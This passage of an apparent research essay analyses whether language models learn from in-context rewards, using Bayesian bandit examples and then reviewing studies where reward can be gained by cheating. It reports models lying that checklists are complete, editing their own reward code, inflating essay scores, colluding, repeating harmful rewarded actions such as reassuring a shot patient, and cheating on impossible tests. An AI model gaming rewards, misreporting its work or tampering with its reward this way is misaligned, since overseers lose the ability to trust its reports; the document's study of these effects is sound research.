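Suppose a learner has two arms and considers two tasks equally likely. In task 1, arm A gives a reward with probability 0.8 and arm B with probability 0.2. In task 2, the probabilities are reversed. The learner pulls A and gets no reward. That outcome has probability 0.2 in task 1 and 0.8 in task 2, so its belief in task 2 rises to 80 percent, and it pulls B next with probability 80 percent. If B gives a reward, the learner's belief in task 2 rises to 94 percent, since 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94.

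This learner does what the reinforcement account requires. A's failure makes it less likely to pull A, and B's payout makes it more likely to pull B. It still explores, because it would pull A 6 percent of the time, and it explores less as it becomes more certain. If A had paid and B had failed, the probabilities would have been reversed, so the learner is fully sensitive to flipped rewards.

Lee and colleagues also show that, for tasks with finitely many situations and actions, the network's total regret over *K* episodes grows no faster than roughly √*K*. Quadrupling the number of episodes roughly doubles this limit, so the limit on regret per episode roughly halves. Showing that a network is a posterior sampler would therefore support the view that it performs reinforcement learning.

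However, a learner can use Bayes' rule correctly and still fail to learn. Wang and colleagues show that the training loss determines how a perfectly trained network acts on its posterior. The logarithmic loss above leads to posterior sampling. Squared error, a common choice when actions are numbers such as prices, leads the network to play the posterior mean of the best action.

For example, suppose a seller thinks two demand curves are equally likely. On one, a price of *p* sells 56 − 7*p* units, and the best price is 4. On the other, it sells 36 − 3*p* units, and the best price is 6. The average of the two best prices is 5, and at that price both curves predict 21 sales. A seller who charges 5 therefore learns nothing and charges 5 again, losing 7 or 3 in revenue each time, depending on which curve is right. A posterior sampler would charge 4 or 6 and soon find out which curve is right.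 Wang and colleagues prove that such cases exist, although their networks never got stuck like this in experiments. They suggest that the networks' small errors work as exploration.

### When a Bayesian learner ignores its rewards

The learner with two arms assumed that its rewards were real. Suppose instead that it starts out 90 percent sure that the reward field is noise, showing a reward half the time whichever arm it pulls. It divides the remaining 10 percent equally between the two tasks with real rewards. If the field is noise, the learner cannot tell the tasks apart.

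When A fails, the learner's doubt does not change, because the failure had a probability of 0.5 if the field is noise and also 0.5 on average if it is real (half of 0.2 plus half of 0.8). The table compares this sceptical learner with the trusting one.

| Results shown | Trusting learner: belief in task 2 | Sceptic: belief that the field is noise | Sceptic: belief in task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% | 50% |
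| A fails | 80% | 90% | 53% |
| A fails, B pays | 94% | 87% | 56% |
| A pays (flipped) | 20% | 90% | 47% |
| A pays, B fails (flipped) | 6% | 87% | 44% |

Flipping both results moves the trusting learner's belief by 88 points and the sceptic's by 12. An experimenter who flipped the rewards would conclude that the sceptic hardly uses them, even though the sceptic applies Bayes' rule perfectly. Kwon and colleagues found that flipping the scores made little difference. Their models may have been imitating, or they may have assigned a low probability to the scores being meaningful. Separately, a strong prior about which answer is good can also hide the effect of rewards.

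A Bayesian learner with a sceptical prior needs seven results in a row that favour the same task before it considers the rewards more likely to be real than noise, or about fifteen results if one in five points the wrong way. Such a prior could therefore explain some of the disagreement between Kwon's experiments, which used short histories, and Monea's, which used long ones.

Beliefs about who chose the actions can have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues trained a second network on records that contained extra examples of the best action, so the choices revealed information about the task. The network behaved like a cautious algorithm that favors options with plenty of evidence behind them.

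In the two-armed example, suppose the learner believes that an expert chose the arms in its history and picks the better one 90 percent of the time. The history shows that the expert pulled A and got nothing. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 in task 1 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 in task 2, so the learner still thinks there is a 69 percent chance that A is better. It pulls A again despite the failure because it trusts the expert's choice. A language model trained mainly on finished work might treat its own earlier attempts as an expert's choices, and so appear to imitate them.

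### Testing whether trained networks are posterior samplers

In practice, no network fits its training distribution exactly. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* tests two conditions that every posterior sampler must meet, whatever its prior.

In a bandit with fixed payouts, each arm's number of pulls and total reward contain all the information in the history about the task, so a posterior sampler must choose with the same probabilities when the history changes but those totals don't. Researchers tested this by sorting the results from the lowest reward to the highest. In a second test, they replaced each arm's rewards with the arm's average plus random noise that sums to zero.

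The second condition, the martingale property, concerns imagined results. A learner that imagines its next 100 actions and rewards gains no information, because everything it imagines comes from its own beliefs. A single imagined future may change its choices, but the changes must average to zero over many imagined futures.

The networks were small four-layer transformers, trained on 80,000 five-armed bandits or 800,000 ten-armed ones. The standard Decision-Pretrained Transformer predicts only actions, so it can't generate imagined rewards. The researchers therefore trained one variant to predict the best action and its reward, and another to predict the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling.

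Each test of the first condition used 5,000 new tasks. The standard network failed all 56 tests, with a largest p-value of 0.00023, and both variants failed too. The best-action variant also failed every martingale test, each based on 5,000 imagined futures. The variant trained on Thompson sampling failed all but two martingale tests (p = 0.099 and 0.094), both among the 15 that used bandits with yes-or-no rewards and started from its own play.

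Sensitivity to order does not explain the failures. The researchers built a version of the model whose output doesn't depend on the order of its history. It passed the sorting test automatically but still failed the tests with replaced rewards and imagined futures.

These results rule out exact posterior sampling in these networks, but they don't show that the networks are far from it. With 5,000 samples, even a tiny average difference gives a very small p-value. On bandits with normally distributed rewards, the variant trained on Thompson sampling had nearly the same regret as Thompson sampling itself, although its action probabilities differed.

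Some of the altered histories were also unlike anything in training. The added noise ranged from −1 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.58, while the real rewards had a standard deviation of 0.3. A posterior sampler given the true standard deviation would ignore the extra spread, but a network may handle unfamiliar inputs badly and still be close to Bayesian on familiar ones.

The best-action variant can also fail the martingale test when its beliefs are perfect. Suppose arm A gives a reward half the time, and arm B either always gives one or never does, with equal probability. A perfectly trained variant simulates B's reward only in futures where B is the best arm, so B always gives a reward in them. Half of the simulated futures make the variant certain that B is good, and the other half leave its belief at 50 percent. Its average belief rises from 50 to 75 percent, so it fails the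 test. The variant trained on Thompson sampling avoids this problem because it simulates whatever comes next in a record, so its failures are better evidence of flawed beliefs.

### Do language models update as Bayesians should?

The bandit tests adapted an earlier method for language models from *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024), which explains the martingale property with a drug trial. A model reads the results of 50 patients. It can then predict the next patient's result directly, or first make up results for many more patients and then predict one. If the model is Bayesian, the two predictions must agree when the second is averaged over many made-up sets.

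They tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three simple artificial tasks. The property held when the models generated short sequences, but their predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would.

This kind of drift matters for ICRL because the model keeps reading its own earlier attempts. These could change its behaviour from one episode to the next, and so raise or lower its scores, without any information from the rewards.

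Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reach a more favourable conclusion because they require only an approximate match to Bayesian inference. They tested open models of up to about 12 billion parameters on coin flips. Before seeing any flips, all the models favoured heads. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 percent, even when the prompt stated a different bias. Three example flips improved the predictions significantly, but even 100 did not remove the error completely. Larger models were no better.

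The researchers then showed the models 50 flips of a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time, followed by 50 flips of one that does so 25 percent of the time. An exact Bayesian who assumes a single coin would adjust too slowly after the change. The models' predictions fitted a rule that discounts old flips better. The rule keeps two running counts, α for heads and β for tails, and estimates the probability of heads as α/(α + β). Before each flip is added, it multiplies both counts by a factor γ:

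α ← γα + 1 for heads, β ← γβ + 1 for tails.

With γ = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and the values fitted to the models were slightly below 1. If γ were 0.9, the counts would never total more than about ten flips, so the model would never be more certain than someone who had seen ten.

A learner that discounts old coin flips passes the martingale test, because flips simulated from its own estimate don't change that estimate on average. Falck and colleagues found that language models fail this test. The discounting learner instead fails the order test, because it gives recent flips more weight. If language models treat rewards the way they treat coin flips, they will give too much weight to the latest scores and may go back to an approach that failed long ago.

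*BayesBench* (2026) also uses coin flips to track how models' beliefs change as evidence accumulates over a conversation. The model answers with the letter A or B, and the researchers vary which letter stands for heads so that a preference for one letter can't be mistaken for a belief about the coin.

### Comparisons instead of rewards

A Bayesian learner can learn about its task from any observation that is more likely in one task than in another, not only from rewards. In the two-armed example, suppose an adviser names the better arm correctly 80 percent of the time. If the adviser names B, the learner's belief in task 2 rises to 80 percent, just as it did when A failed.

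Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, trained networks whose context contains only such comparisons. The context shows either which of two actions is better at each step or which of two whole attempts is better. Their first method keeps Lee's training objective and replaces the rewards with comparisons. A second method, for step-by-step comparisons, also drops the labels for the best action.

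In Dark Room, the networks that read comparisons matched the Decision-Pretrained Transformer when the recorded play was good and did worse otherwise. In controlling a simulated robot hand, the second method consistently beat the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. Comparisons of whole attempts worked less well. Even so, on the robot task, networks with at most three recorded attempts in their context did considerably better than a standard algorithm trained on the new task for 1,000 episodes.

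The researchers still generated the comparisons from a hidden reward function. The first option wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−d</sup>), where *d* is its advantage over the second, so an option with an advantage of 1.4 wins about 80 percent of the time. The study therefore shows that a network can infer a task from the same information in a different form. High scores don't show that the network updates its beliefs correctly, since some networks in the bandit tests also performed well without updating correctly.

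### Can the account explain any result?

If we can choose the prior after seeing the result, the Bayesian account fits almost any behavior. If a model follows flipped rewards, we can say its prior treats rewards as reliable. If it ignores them, we can say its prior treats them as noise, and if it repeats actions that failed, we can say its prior assumes an expert chose them. These explanations support the account only if we have evidence for the prior besides the result.

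One remedy is to measure the prior first, as Gupta and colleagues did by recording each model's predictions before showing it any coin flips. Researchers who train a Decision-Pretrained Transformer choose its training tasks, so they know which prior it should have. But nobody has measured how much weight a language model gives to the scores shown beside its own programs.

Another remedy is to test conditions that Bayesian inference must satisfy under any prior, such as the martingale property. The tested networks and language models violate these conditions, so they are not exactly Bayesian. They may still be approximately Bayesian, but that claim is hard to refute until someone specifies how large a deviation would count against it.

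The account makes one prediction that the others don't make in their simplest forms, which is that a learner's trust in rewards should depend on how informative earlier rewards were. Suppose the two-armed learner starts out undecided about whether the field is noise. After reading ten results, five favouring each task, it becomes 90 percent confident that the field is noise, because a real reward field would rarely be so evenly divided. It now holds the same belief as the sceptic in the earlier example, so it will respond only weakly to true rewards.

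To test this on a language model, an experimenter could show one copy ten attempts with random scores and another copy the same attempts with true scores. The experimenter would then show both copies the same new attempts with true scores, flip those scores, and measure how much each copy's behaviour changes. A Bayesian learner should respond more strongly if its earlier scores were true. A learner that raises the probability of rewarded actions by a fixed amount should respond equally in both cases, and an imitator shouldn't respond in either. Kwon's experiments don't test this prediction, because each run used the same kind of score throughout.

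## Experiments in which the reward can be gained by cheating

A model that solves a puzzle for a reward might have solved it anyway. A change in behaviour is easier to attribute to the reward when the model is rewarded for something it would normally avoid, such as lying about a checklist. Kwon and colleagues did not test rewards that conflict with a model's preferences, and they suspect that scores printed beside earlier attempts would rarely override those preferences. Several groups have tested such rewards, but most left out the comparison that would show whether the reward caused the change in behaviour.

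### What each account predicts

A model has to find an exploit before it can repeat it. On the reinforcement account, low rewards for honest attempts make the model try other things, and once a cheat has been rewarded, the model switches to it faster the larger its advantage over honest work. An imitator doesn't respond to low rewards in this way, but it will repeat a cheat that appears in its context even if the score beside it is low. In a search loop, the program keeps proposals by their scores, so it can keep a cheat that the model didn't recognize as one. On the Bayesian account, a model that initially assigns a very high probability to the user wanting honest work would treat the reward for a cheat as a scoring error and continue as before.

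An experimenter could separate the reinforcement account from the imitation account by showing two copies of a model the same cheat, with a high score for one copy and a low score for the other. The cheat should appear at the same position in both histories, because a cheat that has just been rewarded is normally the latest entry, and Kwon's model copied its best program most often from that position.

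### How imitation alone spreads an exploit

Suppose a model cheats in 1 percent of its attempts and always passes the test when it does, while its honest attempts pass 30 percent of the time. A program deletes the failures, and the model imitates the attempts that passed. Each round then multiplies the odds of cheating by 1/0.3, or about 3.3, according to the filtering rule derived for Monea's experiments.

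| Round | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that pass | Attempts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 31% | 30% |
| 1 | 3% | 32% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 37% | 27% |
| 3 | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| 4 | 55% | 69% | 13% |

After four rounds, the pass rate has more than doubled, but the rate of honest solutions has fallen by more than half. If the program kept every attempt, cheating would stay near 1 percent.

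Cheating spreads faster when honest attempts pass less often. If they passed 90 percent of the time, four rounds would raise cheating from 1 percent to only 1.5 percent. If they passed 5 percent of the time, two rounds would raise it to 80 percent.

These figures assume many attempts per round. With only 20 attempts, there is an 18 percent chance that the first round contains a cheat. If it does, the program keeps the cheat along with about six honest passes, and the cheating rate jumps from 1 percent to about 15 percent. A single run can therefore look honest for many rounds and then change abruptly.

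The learner in this example never sees a reward. A rising rate of cheating is therefore weak evidence that a model reads its rewards, unless the experimenter has ruled out a filter as the cause.

### Cheats that win a selection

A program can also select cheats without showing the model any history. Suppose it requests *N* independent drafts and submits the one with the highest score, and a cheat outscores every honest draft. If each draft has a 1 percent chance of being a cheat, the program submits a cheat with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>N</sup>. This is about 10 percent with ten drafts and 63 percent with a hundred, although the model still cheats in only 1 percent of its drafts.

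How often a cheat is submitted depends heavily on the scoring scale. If drafts can only pass or fail, a cheat scores the same as an honest pass. A program that picks at random among the passing drafts then submits a cheat about 3 percent of the time, even with a hundred drafts. If the score is graded and has no ceiling, a cheat can outscore the honest drafts and be picked more often.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* cites a proof that optimising an imperfect score at inference time, with the model frozen, often makes a loss of true performance inevitable. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues; reprinted as an appendix to *SpecBench*, 2026) measured how often the gains are false when agents repeatedly revise their code. Three frontier models, in five agent set-ups, worked on code for graphics processors and for optimisation problems. The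 agents worked towards a stand-in that was easier to run than the real tasks, which the researchers held back.

In 73.8 percent of the experiments on graphics code and 46.8 percent of those on optimization problems, the stand-in score rose but performance on the real tasks did not. These percentages include every such case, so some may be due to lucky scores or code that fitted the stand-in too closely rather than deliberate cheating. A loop that only kept the best-scoring program would also produce some of these false gains, even if the model ignored its scores.

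### Lying about a checklist

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, gave language models five tasks in which only cheating earns a high reward. They adapted the tasks from Denison and colleagues, who had trained models on them in order of severity.

| Task | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Philosophical sycophancy | Agreeing with the user's stated view on a philosophical question |
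| Tool-use flattery | Rating deliberately poor poems at least 3 out of 5 |
| Nudged rubric modification | Reporting that a checklist is complete when it isn't, although a note in the file says the user will check |
| Insubordinate rubric modification | The same false report, with a checklist that lacks the note |
| Reward tampering | Editing the code that calculates the model's own reward |

The instructions told the model that it was in reinforcement learning training and that helpful, harmless answers would score highest. It could type commands and write private reasoning that, according to the instructions, neither the user nor the training process could see. After a low-reward attempt, the program showed the model the reward and asked it to reflect on how to do better. The model then tried again with its earlier attempts and reflections in the context. A run ended when an attempt earned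 a high reward or after a fixed number of attempts (ten for gpt-4o-mini).

On the insubordinate checklist task, gpt-4o-mini lied in 2 percent of its 512 runs, but never in 10,240 single attempts without a history. The other models (gpt-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview) lied in up to 97 percent of runs. Both gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o found the exploits in the three milder tasks, but neither tampered with its reward.

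Repeated trying doesn't explain these results. If an event never happens in 10,240 attempts, its true rate is very probably below 3/10,240, or 0.03 percent. At that rate, ten independent attempts would produce a lie in at most about 0.3 percent of runs, or one or two out of 512, but gpt-4o-mini lied in roughly ten. To reach 97 percent in ten independent attempts, a model would have to lie in about 30 percent of single attempts. The single-attempt rate was 1.1 percent for o1-mini and 0.2 percent for gpt-4o. McKee-Reid and colleagues don't report it for o1-preview.

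Imitation of earlier attempts doesn't explain the results either. Each run stopped at the first successful lie, so until then the model had seen only attempts that failed to earn the reward. A model that only copied them would have kept failing.

The experiment does not show whether the reward or the request to reflect caused the change, because McKee-Reid and colleagues ran no version with a false or missing reward. On the checklist tasks, the numerical reward gave the model little extra information. Every honest report earned −1, and the program requested a reflection only after a low reward, so the model could have inferred from the request alone that it had failed.

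The model also had only two possible answers, because it had to write either "True" or "False" in a file. The honest answer was "False", so a model that concluded it should answer differently would write "True". In some runs, models instead tried to finish the incomplete items, although they had been told it was too late for that.

Asking the model to reflect without showing it the reward would measure the effect of the request alone. It would also be useful to give the honest report a high reward and then ask for the same reflection. If the model lied just as often, the lying would have little to do with reward.

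Even with these additions, the experiment would show only how a model finds an exploit. To test whether the model reuses an exploit that has earned reward, the runs would have to continue after the first success.

Reward tampering appeared only after McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-4o-mini. They worked through the first four tasks in order, collecting successful attempts at each one and training the model on them. The trained model edited its reward function, though very rarely, in two of three training series when the attempts came from runs with reflection, and never when they came from single attempts. However, two of the three single-attempt series ended early because the model produced too few successful cheats to train on, so those models were trained less on cheating.

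### Essay scores that rise without better essays

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, looked for reward hacking in a task where honest work also earns reward. One copy of a language model edited college application essays, and another copy scored them from 1 to 10 and suggested changes. Both copies followed the same rubric. They repeated this process for five rounds on each of 23 human-written essays. Human annotators then scored every version without seeing the earlier ones.

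With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores improved in the later rounds. There was no such gap for grammar and punctuation, where GPT-3.5 and the annotators both gave steadily higher scores.

Pan and colleagues also showed each GPT-3.5 essay to a copy of the judge that had not read the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflated scores therefore depended on the judge having seen earlier rounds, not on a trick in the essays that fools GPT-3.5 whenever it reads them. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a judge that sees the editor follow its suggestions may score more generously even if the editor has learned nothing about what earns a high score.

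Generosity doesn't fully explain the gap. The gap was clear when judge and editor both saw one earlier round, and larger when both saw three. It was not statistically significant when one saw three rounds and the other saw one, although a judge that saw three rounds should still have scored generously. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of a model with the same context come to misread the rubric in the same way. They did not test an editor that saw the written suggestions without the scores, so it is unclear whether the scores affected its revisions.

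Pan and colleagues contrast their result with a 2024 study of feedback loops by another team, led by Alexander Pan. As they describe it, a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement from simulated readers, and the tweets became more toxic. The score still tracked engagement, but it did not account for toxicity. A model that already knows that provocative posts attract attention could write such tweets because the prompt asks for engagement, without learning anything from the scores.

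### Agents that remember what paid

More recent experiments give agents a memory of their past decisions and the feedback on them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) uses 40 such histories, written for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each history, a convenient action had earned good feedback. The agent then received a new request for which that action was wrong. In the medical example, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a patient who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

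With the memory, leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the convenient action over the interests of users or the business in more than 60 percent of cases. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Without the memory, the models never did so.

This shows that current models readily repeat bad behavior from their context, but imitation would produce the same result, because the histories already contained the action the model repeated. Running the same 40 cases with the good and bad feedback swapped would show whether the models repeat actions because they were rewarded or simply because they appear in the context.

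The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B and tested the agent's safety every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The researchers conclude that it had learned to link refunds with high ratings.

The reinforcement account predicts that one rewarded refund will outweigh a long record of ordinary service. However, the memory system also retrieves past cases that resemble the new request, so a program may have shown the model the refund whenever a similar complaint came in.

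Another experiment in the same study shows that memory can weaken a model's safeguards even if nobody has rewarded the harmful behaviour. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B solved ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down general strategies. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4 percent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 percent.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) set exact payoffs for mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The model lost 0.2 if it answered directly and 0.7 if it used a coding tool. It first worked through some easy problems, with the outcomes in its history, and then faced hard ones.

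Over five rounds, the share of hard problems on which Qwen3-4B used the tool fell from 45.2 to 24.8 percent. For a version that the researchers had trained to use the tool, that share fell from 57.3 to 17.2 percent, and accuracy on hard problems fell from 59.2 to 45.2 percent. GPT-4.1 mini's tool use fell less, from 58.6 to 47.1 percent.

Skipping the tool is sensible on easy problems that the model can solve without it. On hard problems, using the tool reduces the reward by an extra 0.5, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. A learner that used the rewards well would therefore distinguish between the two kinds of problem. Instead, after skipping the tool on easy problems, the models also skipped it on hard ones. They would do the same if they were copying a history full of direct answers. The main results don't include a run without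 the rewards.

Han and colleagues' second game gives better evidence that outcomes matter. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B decided in each round whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20 percent if enough copies colluded and shrank by 20 percent if too few did. Copies that stayed out kept what they had. Every copy saw the others' choices and the results.

When collusion needed two or four participants, it spread over three rounds, even among copies that the researchers had trained not to collude. When it needed six or eight, collusion declined and often nearly disappeared. A model that only repeated the choices in its history would keep colluding at about the same rate in all four versions of the experiment.

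Each model could also learn from the outcome what the others were likely to do. In one printed example, an agent noted that five of the eight had taken part and guessed that others were thinking the same. Someone who knew the rules could infer this from the list of choices without looking at the payments. The Bayesian account fits this well, since the models were updating their beliefs about the other players.

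### False tests and impossible tasks

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared true and false feedback. A model wrote a program, saw one test that the program had failed, and revised its code, for up to eight turns. In the false version, the researchers swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so no correct program could pass them, and left the other tests correct. They then scored the programs for 184 problems on hidden, correct tests.

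All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got worse as they received the partly false feedback. With correct tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from turn to turn, so the content of the feedback affected it. GPT-5 often changed its program to satisfy the latest test, then changed it back when a correct test arrived.

In Kwon's experiments, by contrast, flipping the scores had little effect. One likely reason is that the model can see what to change from a failed test, which includes an input and the expected output, but can see from a low score only that something is wrong. The models in Chen's experiment never saw their pass rates, so their response is evidence that they use feedback, but not that they learn from a numerical reward.

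Most of the harmful revisions also came from misunderstanding rather than deliberate cheating. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify these revisions, and its labels matched theirs on 47 of 50 examples. For most models, 40 to 70 percent of the harmful revisions changed the program so that it solved a different problem. Code that simply returned the expected answer for a particular test was relatively rare.

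A Bayesian learner could make the same mistake. Suppose a model is 90 percent sure it has understood the problem and expects one test in fifty to be wrong. It then sees a test that contradicts its understanding but fits another reading exactly. The odds become 0.9 × 0.02 against 0.1 × 1, so its confidence in the original reading falls to 15 percent. If that reading was right, the model rewrites a correct program to pass a wrong test.

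How much a model trusts its feedback depends on its training. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to revise programs, and the number of harmful revisions they found rose from 229 to 855. When they added examples with false tests to the training, the number was 85. The model trained with these examples did slightly worse on a separate set of problems with correct tests, as a Bayesian learner would if it trusted its feedback less.

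A high rate of cheating does not by itself show that a model learns in context, because the model may have learned to cheat in training. This limitation applies to the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), an independent evaluator. METR found that the model's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) depends heavily on how one scores cheating, with estimates from about 11 to over 270 hours according to R&D World.

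*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models programming tasks with tests that they can pass only by cheating, and measures how much feedback increases the cheating. On one set of these tasks, the models cheated in 33 percent of cases on average with a single submission, and in 38 percent when they could submit several times with feedback. Most of the cheating therefore doesn't require learning from earlier attempts. Even without learning, two submissions would bring the rate to 55 percent if each had an independent 33 percent chance of cheating.

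Letting the models stop and flag the task for a person had a much larger effect. It cut the cheating rate of GPT-5 from 54 to 9 percent and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. McKee-Reid's tasks offered no honest way to earn the reward, so adding a similar option to them would show how much of the lying came from having no acceptable alternative.
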